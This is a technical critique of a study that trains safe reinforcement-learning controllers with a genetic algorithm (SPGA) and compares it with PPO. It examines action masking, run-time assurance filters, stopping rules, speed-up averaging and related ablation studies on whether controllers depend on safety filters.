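In a genetic algorithm, a candidate's weights stay fixed for the whole episode, and crossover and mutation then change them without using any record of which actions the mask blocked. This doesn't match the explanation given by Robinette and colleagues, who write that masking also makes the safe action more probable once the mask is gone, because "the neural network parameters are updated to reflect this action".

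The remark fits PPO better, since PPO does update weights after individual actions. But even there it is mostly wrong. Huang and Ontañón work through a case with four actions that have equal scores, where the controller happens to take action 1 and gets a reward of 1. The gradient for the four scores is:

```
                          action 1  action 2  action 3  action 4
no mask                     0.75     −0.25     −0.25     −0.25
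mask blocks action 3        0.67     −0.33      0        −0.33
```

The blocked action's score gets a gradient of exactly zero. Its probability without the mask can still rise or fall, because probabilities depend on all the scores. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training therefore penalizes a valid action that turned out badly more than an invalid one, since it lowers the valid action's score and leaves the invalid action's score alone.

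In CartPole, if the mask blocks one of the two pushes, the other has probability 1. The gradient for the chosen action's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability, which is 0. The blocked action's score also has a gradient of 0, so these steps contribute nothing to PPO's policy gradient. Any improvement near the edge must come from training on other states, through shared weights.

The remark would be right for one way of implementing masks, in which the program draws actions from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones, as in the first row above. A success then also pushes the blocked action down. Huang and Ontañón call this "naive" masking. It worked about as well as ordinary masking on small maps, but on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for ordinary masking. The formula in the SPGA study corresponds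 to ordinary masking.

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask after training. The average score, which had been 40 on every map with the mask, fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. The controllers kept some of their skill but gave many impossible commands. The mask had blocked useless actions rather than dangerous ones, so this is only indirect evidence about safety.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* and offer a remedy. They count an action as invalid if it is impossible or catastrophic, such as walking into lava. They argue that a network trained behind a mask gets no signal for distinguishing states where an action is valid from states where it isn't, so they also train the network to predict the mask. Their controllers scored 43.2 with the predicted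 masks and 43.9 with the true ones. This method still depends on the predictions being right, so it doesn't preserve the guarantee of a correct filter.

Zabounidis and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on penalties alone in gradient training. If an action is invalid in most of the states a controller has visited, the updates that discourage it there also discourage it in new states, because the controller uses the same weights in both. A controller walking down a corridor can learn to avoid the "descend" action before it ever reaches the staircase, where the action is valid. Selection doesn't use gradient updates, but it could produce a similar result with RTA penalties. A candidate that never pushes right is never penalized for pushing right at the edge, although it is unlikely to balance the pole for long.

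### Luck and lost winners

A mediocre CartPole controller sometimes gets a perfect score when each candidate runs for only one episode, because each episode starts in a slightly different state and masked controllers in SPGA draw their actions at random.

The stopping rule makes this worse because it uses the best of 30 scores. Suppose every candidate in every generation reaches 200 in only one episode out of five. The chance that at least one of the 30 reaches 200 is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%. The chance that this happens in 30 generations in a row is still 96%. The run would then stop and count the task as solved, although no candidate succeeds more than 20% of the time. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that this rule differs from PPO's, which uses the average over episodes. They argue for using the maximum because mutation produces poor individuals in every generation.

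The final pick doesn't correct the problem. The paper's general description of genetic algorithms includes multiple trials at this stage, but SPGA runs only one more episode per network. Suppose the last population contains one controller that always scores 200 and 29 that score 200 a fifth of the time. About six of the 29 will tie with the reliable one. If the program breaks ties at random, it picks the reliable controller only 17% of the time. Running 30 episodes per network would almost certainly identify it, and would take 900 episodes, or 6% of a full training run.

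A longer test can also reveal failures that repeated short tests can't. CartPole's 200 steps last 4 seconds at the usual time step of 0.02 seconds. A cart that drifts at 0.1 meters per second moves 0.4 meters in that time, which is within a limit of 0.75, but it would move 2 meters in 1,000 steps. *DEMO* (2023), a short companion paper, describes a live demonstration in which masked SPGA and PPO controllers are trained at the 0.75 limit and then tested in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

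The paper also describes no elitism in SPGA, so even an excellent controller lasts only one generation. Each of its children gets about 19 random weights, and the chance that a child has no mutations is less than one in a billion. In the paper's diagram, the stopping check comes after the children have replaced their parents. By then, the networks that met the stopping rule are gone, and their children are first tested in the final episode.

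The genetic algorithm in the EvoRL software library mutates fewer weights by default. Its mutation fraction is 0.01, a twentieth of SPGA's rate, so in a network of 96 weights it would change about one weight instead of 19. It also has a setting for the number of elites.

Because SPGA mutates heavily and keeps no elites, a run can stop early only if good controllers keep reappearing. Selection may have found a region of the search space where most changes do little harm, but an easy task or a series of lucky scores would have the same effect. These explanations can't be told apart by training time alone, which is another reason to include random search in the comparison, with the same filter and stopping rule.

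## The comparison of SPGA with PPO

Robinette and colleagues report that SPGA trained controllers 55 times faster than PPO on average, with similar reward and safety. SPGA was faster in 23 of the 24 settings they tried, so there is little doubt that it finished sooner on their machine. The size of its lead is far less certain, because it depends on how one averages the settings, on a few PPO settings where training took hours, and on measuring training in seconds rather than in amount of experience.

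### The experiments

Robinette and colleagues tested SPGA and PPO with each filter on twelve versions of three tasks. They used six limits on the cart's position in CartPole, from 0.25 to 1.5, and three grid sizes in FrozenLake. In Knapsack, they used sets of 5, 50 and 100 items, with repeats allowed, for which the best possible totals were 36, 103 and 104 respectively.

The PPO implementation came from RLlib, an open-source library, and used its default configuration. In every setting, each method was trained with the same five random seeds, and the training times were averaged. One of the five seeds, seed 4, was then drawn at random, and the controllers trained with it were tested for 500 episodes. The returns and safety figures therefore come from a single training run of each method in each setting.

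In the table, "safe" is the percentage of SPGA's test steps on which the safety condition held. PPO's figure is 100.0 in every row.

```
                    training time, s    speed-       return        safe,
                     SPGA       PPO       up      SPGA     PPO       %
CartPole, RTA
  limit 1.5            11       178       16     200.0   198.8    100.0
  limit 1.25           11       193       18     200.0   196.4    100.0
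  limit 1.0            11       185       17     199.7   199.8    100.0
  limit 0.75           15       150      9.7     166.5   200.0    100.0
  limit 0.5            15       123      8.4     199.9   199.6    100.0
  limit 0.25           13       150       12     158.5   199.9     96.1
CartPole, masking
  limit 1.5            39       148      3.8     200.0   198.5    100.0
  limit 1.25           56       418      7.4     200.0   199.5    100.0
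  limit 1.0            58       247      4.2     200.0   200.0    100.0
  limit 0.75           51       419      8.2     200.0   199.7    100.0
  limit 0.5           168       159     0.95     200.0   196.4    100.0
  limit 0.25          132       156      1.2     200.0   200.0    100.0
FrozenLake, RTA
  8×8                 5.5    18,345    3,341      1.00    1.00    100.0
  16×16                14    18,196    1,335      0.86    1.00    100.0
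  32×32                55    20,274      366      0.54    0.00    100.0
FrozenLake, masking
  8×8                 8.8       109       12      1.00    1.00    100.0
  16×16                13       369       29      1.00    1.00    100.0
  32×32                20     5,323      266      1.00    1.00    100.0
Knapsack, RTA
  5 items             1.1       557      531      36.0    36.0    100.0
  50 items             51    15,493      304      95.0   102.0    100.0
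  100 items            55    17,245      178      99.0    99.0    100.0
Knapsack, masking
  5 items             2.5       115       46      36.0    34.2    100.0
  50 items             21       458       22      94.0   103.0    100.0
  100 items            32     2,285       71     104.0   104.0    100.0
```

### Where SPGA fell short

With masking, SPGA loses most of its speed advantage over PPO when the track gets short. At a limit of 0.5 it took slightly longer than PPO, and at 0.25 it was only 18% faster. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a smaller safe range may slow both methods, because both have to learn a more precise controller. The times don't quite fit that explanation, because PPO took about as long at 0.25 as at 1.5, while SPGA took more than three times as long at the shorter limit. SPGA's masking penalty, which is harder to avoid on a short track, could be part of the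 reason, although PPO used the same reward function.

With RTA, SPGA trained quickly at every limit but produced two poor controllers. The one for a limit of 0.75 averaged 166.5 steps out of 200. The one for 0.25 averaged 158.5 and kept the cart within its limit on only 96.1% of steps, leaving roughly 3,000 unsafe steps over the 500 test episodes. Training took 15 and 13 seconds on average, much less than the masked runs, so these runs probably ended because they met SPGA's criterion for a solved task. Stopping too early is a risk when that criterion uses the best of 30 single episodes. A tight limit can't fully explain the poor results, because SPGA's controller for 0.5 averaged 199.9 steps. Only one seed was tested per setting, so the results can't separate the effect of a bad seed from a weakness in the method.

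Because of rounding, the 100.0% entries can also include unsafe steps. A full CartPole test has 100,000 steps, so nearly 50 of them could be unsafe and the entry would still be 100.0. This seems to have happened to PPO with masking at a limit of 1.25, where one of the plotted trajectories crosses the limit but the entry is 100.0. Robinette and colleagues define a controller as safe if the condition holds at every step of an episode, so the percentage of episodes without a violation would have been a better measure.

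### Where the figure of 55 comes from

The 55 is the geometric mean of the 24 speed-ups, which is the 24th root of their product. This mean suits speed-ups because being twice as fast on one task and half as fast on another cancels out. It is also more cautious here than the ordinary average, which would be 275.

Robinette and colleagues first took the geometric mean for each task and filter:

```
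                 RTA     masking
CartPole        12.95      3.21
FrozenLake    1177.54     45.82
Knapsack       306.16     41.58
```

The geometric mean of these six numbers is 55.28, so the arithmetic is right. But half of the 24 settings are from CartPole, and they contribute only two of the six group means. Each CartPole setting therefore counts half as much as a setting from another task, and SPGA's lead is smallest on CartPole. If every setting counts equally, the geometric mean is about 32.

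Either weighting is defensible, but both obscure a larger difference between the masked settings, where the geometric mean speed-up is about 12, and those with RTA, where it is about 88. The median speed-up over all 24 settings is about 18.

In absolute terms, the average training times add up to 14 minutes for SPGA and 28 hours for PPO. RTA on the three lakes and the two larger knapsacks accounts for 88% of PPO's total, so anything odd about those runs would also affect the figure of 55.

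### When a run counts as finished

SPGA ran for at most 500 generations and PPO for at most 500 training iterations. PPO could stop earlier if its average reward over the last 30 iterations reached the solved score. By default, PPO collects 4,000 steps per iteration, or 20 full CartPole episodes, according to the source code published by Ray, the project behind RLlib. A 2024 copy of Ray has the same default.

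Taken literally, PPO's rule requires about 600 perfect CartPole episodes in a row from a controller that still chooses its actions partly at random. SPGA's rule requires one perfect episode in each of 30 generations, and any of the 30 candidates in a generation can achieve it. A PPO controller that succeeds in 99% of episodes would have a 0.2% chance of passing its test, while an SPGA population whose members each succeed 20% of the time would have a 96% chance of passing its own, as calculated earlier.

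The study's code probably didn't apply a rule quite this strict to PPO. PPO's controller for a limit of 1.25 with RTA averaged only 196.4 in the test, which is hard to reconcile with 600 perfect episodes at the end of training. The 193 seconds it took also seem too short for 500 iterations. Either the code applied a looser rule or the test was harder than the training.

Robinette and colleagues list the different stopping rules among the risks to the study's validity. Mutation produces poor candidates, which is a good reason not to average over the population, but it doesn't justify judging the best candidate by one episode. SPGA could have run each generation's best candidate for 20 more episodes and averaged the results. Over 30 generations, this would add 600 episodes to the existing 900, which is a modest amount of extra time for a method that finishes in seconds.

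The times on the smallest lake raise a different doubt, about how much the evolutionary search achieved. SPGA took 5.49 seconds with RTA and 8.76 with masking, with a spread of ±0.0 over five seeds in both cases. The paper seems to round these spreads to whole seconds, but even so, all five runs in each case must have lasted nearly the same number of generations. Most likely, they either all stopped about as early as the stopping rule allows or all went on to generation 500 without meeting it. If they stopped early, some candidate reached the goal in the first few generations, when the weights were still close to random, so little evolution was needed.

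### The PPO runs that took hours

On the 32×32 lake with RTA, PPO's controller had a return of 0 in the test. Its training run can hardly have reached an average return of 1, so it must have continued to the 500th iteration. The speed-up of 366 in this row is the time PPO spent training without success, divided by the time SPGA took to find a controller that scores 0.54.

Other runs probably reached the cap too. With RTA, PPO took about five hours on all three lakes, while SPGA's time rose tenfold from the smallest to the largest. This would explain why the speed-up falls from 3,341 to 366 as the lake grows. SPGA's advantage increases with complexity on the masked lakes, but with RTA it shrinks on both the lakes and the knapsacks, which contradicts Robinette and colleagues' general claim that it increases with the complexity of the environment.

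PPO needed five hours for the 8×8 lake, although its controller had a perfect return in the test. The penalty is one possible explanation. PPO samples its actions during training, so even a good controller occasionally proposes a move into a hole. The backup then takes over, the penalty pulls the average below 1, and training continues. The shortest crossing takes 14 moves, so 30 iterations contain up to about 8,600 crossings, and a single penalty among them prolongs the run. SPGA's stopping rule is much less strict, because 29 of the 30 candidates can trigger the backup in every generation without delaying the end of the run.

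But the cap accounts for only some of the delay. With masking, PPO finished the 8×8 lake in 109 seconds. If the stopping rule needs 30 complete iterations, each took at most 3.6 seconds, and 500 would take about 30 minutes. The RTA runs took ten times that long. Longer episodes can't be the cause, because every PPO iteration has the same number of steps. The extra prediction that RTA makes at each step can't explain the delay by itself either, because SPGA makes it too and finished in 5.5 seconds. In CartPole, PPO was about as fast with RTA as with masking for most of the limits.

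The remaining explanation is something in how the study's code connected RTA to RLlib in the other two tasks, which the paper doesn't discuss. The largest speed-ups, including the figure of 3,341, probably come more from software and the stopping rule than from any difference in learning.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

Robinette and colleagues don't report how many environment steps each method used, but the stopping rules and RLlib's defaults allow an estimate for CartPole:

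```
                           shortest run       longest run
SPGA  generations                    30               500
      episodes                      900            15,000
      environment steps   up to 180,000   up to 3 million
PPO   iterations                     30               500
      environment steps         120,000         2 million
      weight updates             28,000           470,000
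```

SPGA's step counts are upper limits because poor candidates drop the pole early, but the two methods may still have used similar amounts of experience. The obvious difference, shown in the last line, is that SPGA computes no gradients. PPO goes through each batch of 4,000 steps 30 times, in groups of 128, and updates the weights after every group. Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, move a single network toward its better-scoring random variations. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) notes that their updates need much less computation than those of policy gradient methods.

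PPO may also have had a much bigger network than SPGA. Robinette and colleagues used RLlib's default architecture but did not give its size. If it had two hidden layers of 256 nodes, a common choice, PPO's policy network for CartPole would have had 67,072 weights, not counting the critic, compared with 96 for SPGA. Running PPO with a single hidden layer of 16 nodes would have removed this difference.

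Training time is still a reasonable measure for a user who has a fast simulator and wants a controller soon, but it is a poor guide to anything else. Robinette and colleagues suggest that somebody renting computers to train a controller for a chemical reactor might need them for 0.4 hours instead of 24, which assumes that the factor of 55 carries over to the reactor. If each step of the reactor simulation were slow, both methods would spend most of their time simulating, and the ratio of their training times would approach the ratio of the numbers of steps they take.

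On a physical machine, training relies on the filter at every step, and the time it takes depends almost entirely on the number of steps rather than the speed of the computer. With CartPole's usual time step of 0.02 seconds, a real cart would need 40 minutes for PPO's 120,000 steps and up to an hour for SPGA's 180,000.

PPO can solve CartPole with far less experience than the 120,000 steps in the table. *SNAPO* (2026) tested PPO on a version with 500 steps per episode, and it reached the usual threshold on all three seeds within 50,000 steps. Those 50,000 steps took 128 seconds, and PPO reached the threshold after 55, so it probably needed a little over 20,000 steps. *SNAPO* promotes a rival method, so overstating PPO's performance would give it no advantage. The 120,000 steps therefore result mostly from the stopping rule and the batch size.

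The ranking by time also depends on how one runs each method. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that PPO often reached strong performance sooner than two other gradient-based methods, SAC and TD-MPC2, despite learning less from each step. The paper attributes this lead to collecting experience in 2,048 environments at once. By contrast, RLlib uses two workers by default.

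*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) shows how to set up a fairer comparison. Its tasks include CartPole, and it compares PPO with NEAT, which evolves a network's structure along with its weights. For evolution, it counts steps by multiplying the population by the number of generations and the maximum episode length, and it reports results at ten million steps, the same as PPO's limit. The same calculation would have been easy for SPGA.

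Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that they used default settings for both methods and did little to shape the rewards. They leave tuning, and tests with larger state and action spaces, to future work. But RLlib's defaults are meant for a wide range of problems, while Robinette and colleagues chose SPGA's defaults for these tasks.

### Were the filters on during the test?

The paper doesn't say whether the filters stayed on for the 500 test episodes. If they did, the 100% safety result applies to each controller combined with its filter. The result would be much more impressive if the filters were off, because the controllers would have learned to be safe without help.

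Some evidence suggests that the filters were off, at least in CartPole. The plots label each limit as a "training boundary", and according to the text, a controller could enter an unsafe state and continue. PPO's masked controller did so at 1.25. The filters could still have been on, because a filter that checks the cart's position only one step ahead can let the cart cross the limit.

The lake results suggest the opposite. With RTA on the 32×32 grid, PPO's controller never reached the goal and apparently never fell into a hole. SPGA's controller had a return of only 0.54 and no falls either. This would be normal with a filter in place, but without one an unsuccessful controller can avoid the holes only by getting stuck somewhere safe.

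The perfect scores on other lakes suggest that the ice wasn't slippery. If so, a controller that always takes its highest-scoring action would follow the same route in every episode, and its average return would be 0 or 1. A return of 0.54 would therefore require some randomness, or penalties subtracted from the return. An active filter could cause either, but sampling actions would also produce randomness. Testing each controller with and without the filter would have settled the question.

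### Where the text and the table disagree

PPO with RTA learned safe behavior on the 32×32 FrozenLake but didn't reach the goal, which contradicts the text's claim that every method learned a safe route in every version of the environment. SPGA with RTA also fell short on the two larger lakes.

Robinette and colleagues also call SPGA's routes more efficient, citing the 16×16 lake, where SPGA changes direction twice and PPO 14 times. (They attribute these routes to RTA in the text but label them as masking in the plot.) Fewer turns don't necessarily mean fewer moves. The player has to go 15 cells right and 15 down, so any route that only goes right and down takes 30 moves, however often it turns. Counting moves would have been a better test of efficiency, although fewer turns could still matter for a vehicle that has to slow down for each one.

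The claims about Knapsack are further from the reported results. According to the text, every method found the best packing in every version, except the two RTA methods with 50 items. But with 50 items, SPGA with masking also fell short, scoring 94 out of 103, while PPO with masking scored 103. With 100 items, both RTA methods reached only 99 out of 104. The backup's random choices can't fully explain these shortfalls, because with 50 items SPGA did slightly worse with masking, which has no backup, than with RTA. SPGA's search may have settled on a mediocre packing.

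Some of the spreads in the Knapsack results can't be spreads around the reported averages. With 100 items, masked PPO has a return of 104.0 ± 25.0, but the maximum is 104, so an average of 104 would require every episode to score 104 and the spread to be zero. The average may come from seed 4 and the spread from all five seeds, in which case some of the other PPO runs did much worse than the one in the table.

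The training times have large spreads too. SPGA took 32 ± 48 seconds on the same task. Four runs of 8 seconds and one of 128 would give those numbers, and then no run would have taken close to the average time. With only five runs per setting, individual times would have been more useful than averages.

### Replications and later comparisons

No independent replication of the study seems to have appeared since 2023. The live demonstration in *DEMO* comes from the same team and uses the masked CartPole setting, where SPGA's lead over PPO was largest. Robinette's publication list, as of 2025, includes later papers on hidden messages in images and on malware detection, but no follow-up to SPGA.

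Newer work compares genetic algorithms with PPO, but without safety filters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison. They changed the task during training, for example by reversing the order of the actions, and measured how well each method learned the new task and how much of the old one it forgot. Their tasks included CartPole and a running robot, and their networks ranged from a few hundred weights to more than a million. They first tuned every method on the unchanging version of each task, and they usually ran ten trials.

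The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best, while PPO gradually lost that ability. Evolution strategies forgot less than the genetic algorithm and had the best balance between learning and forgetting in 8 of 18 settings. No gradient-based method was clearly ahead in any of them. These results are good evidence that evolution can compete with PPO when conditions keep changing, but they don't support the claim that SPGA trains faster, because SPGA trained a new controller for each fixed task. The genetic algorithm also differed from SPGA because it followed the design of Such and colleagues, with elitism and no crossover.

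Studies of genetic algorithms usually report the best member of the population, which biases the result upward when scores are noisy. Nisioti and colleagues instead tested a single network whose weights were the average of the whole population's. This is harsh on a genetic algorithm, which never tests that network during the search, and they had to adjust the mutation on some tasks to compensate. SPGA has the upward bias they avoided, since both its stopping rule and its final choice depend on the highest of 30 scores.

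Their noise test would be worth repeating on SPGA. They add random noise to a trained network's weights and measure how much it takes before half of the altered copies fail the task. This could show why some SPGA runs finish early despite heavy mutation. If most altered copies of a winning controller still work, selection has found a robust region of the search space. Otherwise, the early finish is more likely due to luck or an easy task.

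*Benchmark control problems in nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* (2025) applies genetic algorithms to problems in physics. Where comparisons exist, it finds that their results are about as good as those of gradient-based methods, but that they need many more evaluations and take longer. It recommends using gradients whenever one can calculate them reliably. This conflicts with SPGA's results less than it seems to, because PPO only estimates its gradient and uses a lot of computation to do so.

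Work on language models has produced a similar dispute. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticizes a 2025 study in which evolution strategies outperformed GRPO, a gradient-based method. Much of that study used a single dataset, and it didn't thoroughly examine whether the models got worse at other things as training continued. Nisioti and colleagues consider the evidence on forgetting in language models inconclusive so far. Even conclusive results would be weak evidence about SPGA, because its networks are so much smaller.

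Robinette and colleagues didn't compare SPGA with random search, which beat gradient-based methods on some Atari games in Such and colleagues' experiments. It's therefore unknown how many of SPGA's wins needed a genetic algorithm. They also didn't run SPGA or PPO without a filter, so their data can't show whether filters hinder PPO's exploration more than evolution's, which was their original idea.

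## Experiments that vary or remove the safety filter

The SPGA study doesn't establish whether its controllers stay safe after the filter is removed, or how much the choice of filter matters. Other researchers have tested both, but with controllers trained by gradient methods. Their results apply to a genetic algorithm only if their cause doesn't depend on gradients.

### Training with a filter and testing without it

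In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers to measure how a safety filter affects learning. When they reran earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found comparisons that favored the safe method, for example because only its settings had been tuned. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this. Two of the researchers, Hamilton and Johnson, later worked on SPGA with Robinette.

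The 880 controllers cover 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training setup, with ten random seeds each. Hamilton and colleagues ran every trained controller 100 times, with and without the filter. One task is to keep a pendulum upright. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 meters from a target and has to come within 20 meters of it at no more than 0.2 meters per second. The main safety condition for the spacecraft is a speed limit that falls as it approaches the target, from about 0.41 meters per second at 100 meters to 0.24 at 20 meters.

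The four filters differ in how they check safety and how they intervene. An explicit filter checks whether the predicted state is in a set of acceptable states fixed in advance, while an implicit filter simulates the backup controller from that state, as Bastani's method does. When a simplex filter intervenes, it switches to the backup controller. An active set-invariance filter (ASIF) instead makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the system safe. The simplex results are the relevant ones for SPGA because it has only two possible pushes, so its actions can't be adjusted slightly.

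The table gives the docking results for PPO. "Over limit" is the average number of steps per episode on which the controller broke the safety condition with the filter off.

```
                      no penalty                  penalty
                   docked, %   over          docked, %   over
                   on   off    limit         on   off    limit
2D docking
  explicit simplex 85    83     155          88    89     1.2
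  implicit simplex 92    34     148          73    46     148
  explicit ASIF    96    23     127          93    80     153
  implicit ASIF    96    19     115          95    77     156
3D docking
  explicit simplex 60    55     134          94    93     1.0
  implicit simplex 50    44     152          89    92     1.2
  explicit ASIF    68    54     133          89    89     6.0
  implicit ASIF     3     0      90           3     0      78
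```

Without a penalty, none of the filters produced controllers that kept to the speed limit on their own. Controllers can fail in this way and still have a high docking rate. In two dimensions, controllers trained with the explicit simplex filter docked almost as often without it, but they exceeded the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps. Hamilton and colleagues define dependence as a large drop in return and docking rate when the filter is off, so these controllers count as independent under that definition.

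The pendulum controllers showed almost no dependence on the safety filter, but the task was too easy to reveal much. PPO controllers trained without any filter never triggered it in the tests.

Whether a controller became dependent on the filter also varied with the random seed, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes learn to depend on it. SPGA's tests used one seed per setting, which would have been too few to show whether its controllers learn this dependence, even if the filter had been off.

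Results from ten seeds are still very noisy. Hamilton and colleagues trained a new group of unfiltered controllers for each of the four filters, and these groups should differ only by chance. With a penalty for speeding, their docking rates in two dimensions were 68%, 69%, 76% and 93%. A gap of 20 points between two filters in the table may therefore be due to chance. The difference between 1 and 150 steps over the limit is much harder to attribute to chance, since all four unfiltered groups averaged about one step.

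Without a penalty, evolution should also fail to produce safe behavior, because selection doesn't favor a safe controller over a corrected one when their returns are equal, as in the earlier CartPole example.

### How large the penalty was

Adding a penalty for each intervention by the filter nearly eliminated speeding for three of the eight combinations of filter and task, and greatly reduced it for a fourth. It didn't help the other four. Part of the reason may be that the penalty was only 0.001 per intervention, whereas the penalty for speeding was at least 0.1 per step. A spacecraft flying at the speed limit 100 meters out receives a reward of about 0.005 per step for getting closer, which is five times the penalty for an intervention. It could therefore increase its reward by flying fast and relying on the filter to brake.

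Some of the filters also seem to have let the spacecraft exceed the speed limit. The test returns include all the penalties, even for controllers trained without them. With the explicit simplex filter on, controllers trained without penalties in two dimensions averaged a return of −22.5. A crash subtracts only 1, and the average of 242 interventions subtracts 0.24, so most of the loss must come from speeding. When Hamilton and colleagues trained with penalties, a filter that allowed speeding would have exposed the controller to the speeding penalty, which is larger than the intervention penalty.

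That would explain the simplex results. In two dimensions, the implicit simplex filter appears to have kept the system within the limit, since controllers trained with it and without penalties averaged a return of 2.0. That left only the small penalty, which didn't prevent dependence on the filter. Controllers trained with the other three simplex filters all had strongly negative returns without penalties, and all kept to the limit when trained with penalties. The ASIF results fit this pattern less closely.

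Hamilton and colleagues conclude that explicit simplex filters are best for training, because they intervene late and leave more room to explore. But if the explicit simplex filter let some unsafe actions through, the comparison between filters was partly a comparison between penalties. They leave varying the size of the penalty to future work.

Tournament selection in a genetic algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so the size of a penalty matters only if it changes that order. If two CartPole candidates both balance the pole for 200 steps and one is penalized, a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect on selection as a penalty of 1. If one lasts 200 steps and the other 180, the small penalty has no effect. SPGA could therefore use a tiny penalty to break ties, without the risk that avoiding penalties becomes more rewarding than doing the task. This would work best where many candidates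 have equal returns, as in CartPole, and would do little where returns are noisy.

The most reliable setup overall had no filter during training, only a penalty for breaking the safety condition. When the training itself has to be safe, that setup isn't an option, and Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty for each intervention, which is how SPGA uses RTA.

### Replacing, projecting or masking

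In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared masking with two ways of correcting an action after the controller has chosen it. Replacement substitutes a random safe action or one chosen by a backup controller, while projection substitutes the safe action closest to the original. They tested all three methods with five reinforcement learning algorithms on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that has to stabilize itself in two dimensions.

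All three methods kept the system safe in every experiment. Krasowski and colleagues computed a set of states that the controller can always stay within, and checked that every possible next state was in it. This check avoids the weakness of a one-step test on CartPole's position. Replacement gave the best average performance across the five algorithms, and a penalty for each intervention improved it further, which agrees with most of Hamilton's PPO results.

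Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that one may not exist when actions are discrete. In Knapsack, for instance, no item is naturally closest to another. The options for SPGA are therefore replacement and masking, and its results favor masking. The masked controllers scored at least as well as those with RTA in 11 of the 12 versions of its tasks.

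The contradiction is weak because SPGA's scores come from one seed per setting and its two filters applied different penalties. More importantly, the benchmark's ranking may depend on gradient-based learning. Masking changes which scores a gradient method can adjust at each step, whereas replacement gives the learner the outcome of an action it didn't choose. A genetic algorithm doesn't adjust anything at individual steps, so the filters could easily rank differently. Running SPGA with the same penalty for both filters would be a better guide than the benchmark.

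When a filter replaces an action, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the replacement. Hamilton and colleagues tried this with PPO, and it usually performed worst among their setups. On the pendulum, where the maximum return is 1,000, this setup averaged 851 with the filter and 307 without it. The unfiltered episodes lasted 65 of 200 steps. In docking, its success rate never exceeded 3%.

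Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the interventions kept PPO from exploring alternatives. Another likely reason is that PPO estimates its gradient as if the controller had sampled the recorded actions itself. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and doesn't need this assumption, scored 985 on the pendulum with the same change. Neither problem affects a genetic algorithm, because it doesn't learn from single actions.

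### Removing the filter from training

A filter can also help a controller learn to do something risky. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the controller chooses an action and how long to hold it before the next update. Long intervals save computation and communication and earn more reward, but an unstable machine can fall over while the controller waits. The experiments used DQN with three seeds on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-dimensional quadrotor, with 168 to 792 discrete combinations of action and interval.

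The filter predicts the state at the end of the chosen interval. If the predicted angle or position is too large, the backup controller takes over and uses the shortest interval. Each takeover incurs a 100-point penalty. Haroon and colleagues also trained controllers without the takeover or its penalty. In a separate experiment, they removed the takeover and used an adjustable penalty that grows when the controller triggers the safety check too often. The table shows the average interval in seconds for the best controller saved during each training run.

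```
                              pendulum   cart-pole   quadrotor
takeover and fixed penalty      0.385      0.308       0.281
adjustable penalty only         0.304      0.149       0.188
neither                         0.266      0.167       0.222
```

Controllers trained with the filter held their actions 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as those trained with neither part. They also stayed closer to the target position on the cart-pole and the quadrotor. The adjustable penalty gave only some of the advantage on the pendulum and none on the other two tasks. On the quadrotor, the angle still exceeded the safety threshold on 35% of steps. These results suggest that the takeover mattered more than the penalty, although the two penalties differed and nobody tested the takeover without a penalty.

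The results depend on picking the best saved controller. At the end of training, the filtered cart-pole controllers averaged only 0.150 seconds, and the backup took over on about 12% of steps.

Haroon and colleagues attribute the advantage to the hard override, which lets the controller commit to long intervals without hedging. The same reasoning should apply to evolution. Without a filter, a candidate that waits slightly too long may drop the pole and lose most of its return, so selection would favor cautious candidates. A filter instead penalizes the mistake and lets the episode continue, but if the penalty is as large as 100 points, selection could still favor caution.

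The ablation removed the filter from both training and testing, so it doesn't directly measure how much the trained controllers depend on the filter. How often the filter intervenes gives some indication, since removing a filter that never intervenes in a test wouldn't change the result. At the intervals in the table, a 50-second episode has roughly 130 to 180 decisions. The best filtered controllers triggered the backup about once every two episodes on the pendulum, once every 15 on the cart-pole and three or four times per episode on the quadrotor. The cart-pole controllers would therefore probably get through most episodes without the filter, while the quadrotor controllers still needed it. Robinette and colleagues could have reported intervention counts for SPGA without running more tests.

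The results differed on a larger quadrotor task, with 12 state variables. The filter never intervened in tests of the finished SAC controller. Removing it from training barely changed the interval, which was 0.310 seconds compared with 0.302, but roughly doubled a measure of how far the quadrotor tilted.

Haroon and colleagues also tried PPO on the pendulum, where its best average interval was only about 0.09 seconds. It either settled on very short intervals or kept triggering the filter. They attribute this to the large, rare penalties, which methods that reuse stored experience can learn from more easily. Hamilton and colleagues had found the opposite in docking, where PPO usually succeeded and SAC docked in at most 11% of episodes, though they had chosen their rewards with PPO in mind. Neither gradient method seems to work better with a filter in general. Hamilton and colleagues also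 found that PPO often learned from less experience with a filter than without one, which weakens the case for SPGA because it started from the idea that filters make exploration harder for reinforcement learning.

An experiment could separate these effects for SPGA by training it with and without the filter, and with and without the penalty, then testing every controller with the filter off. Running the four combinations with ten seeds each would take around nine hours at the training times in the SPGA study, or less if the runs stop early.

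### Valid actions that disappear

Gradient training without a mask can teach a controller to avoid "descend" in a corridor before it ever reaches a staircase. A genetic algorithm mostly avoids this side effect. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the side effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions.

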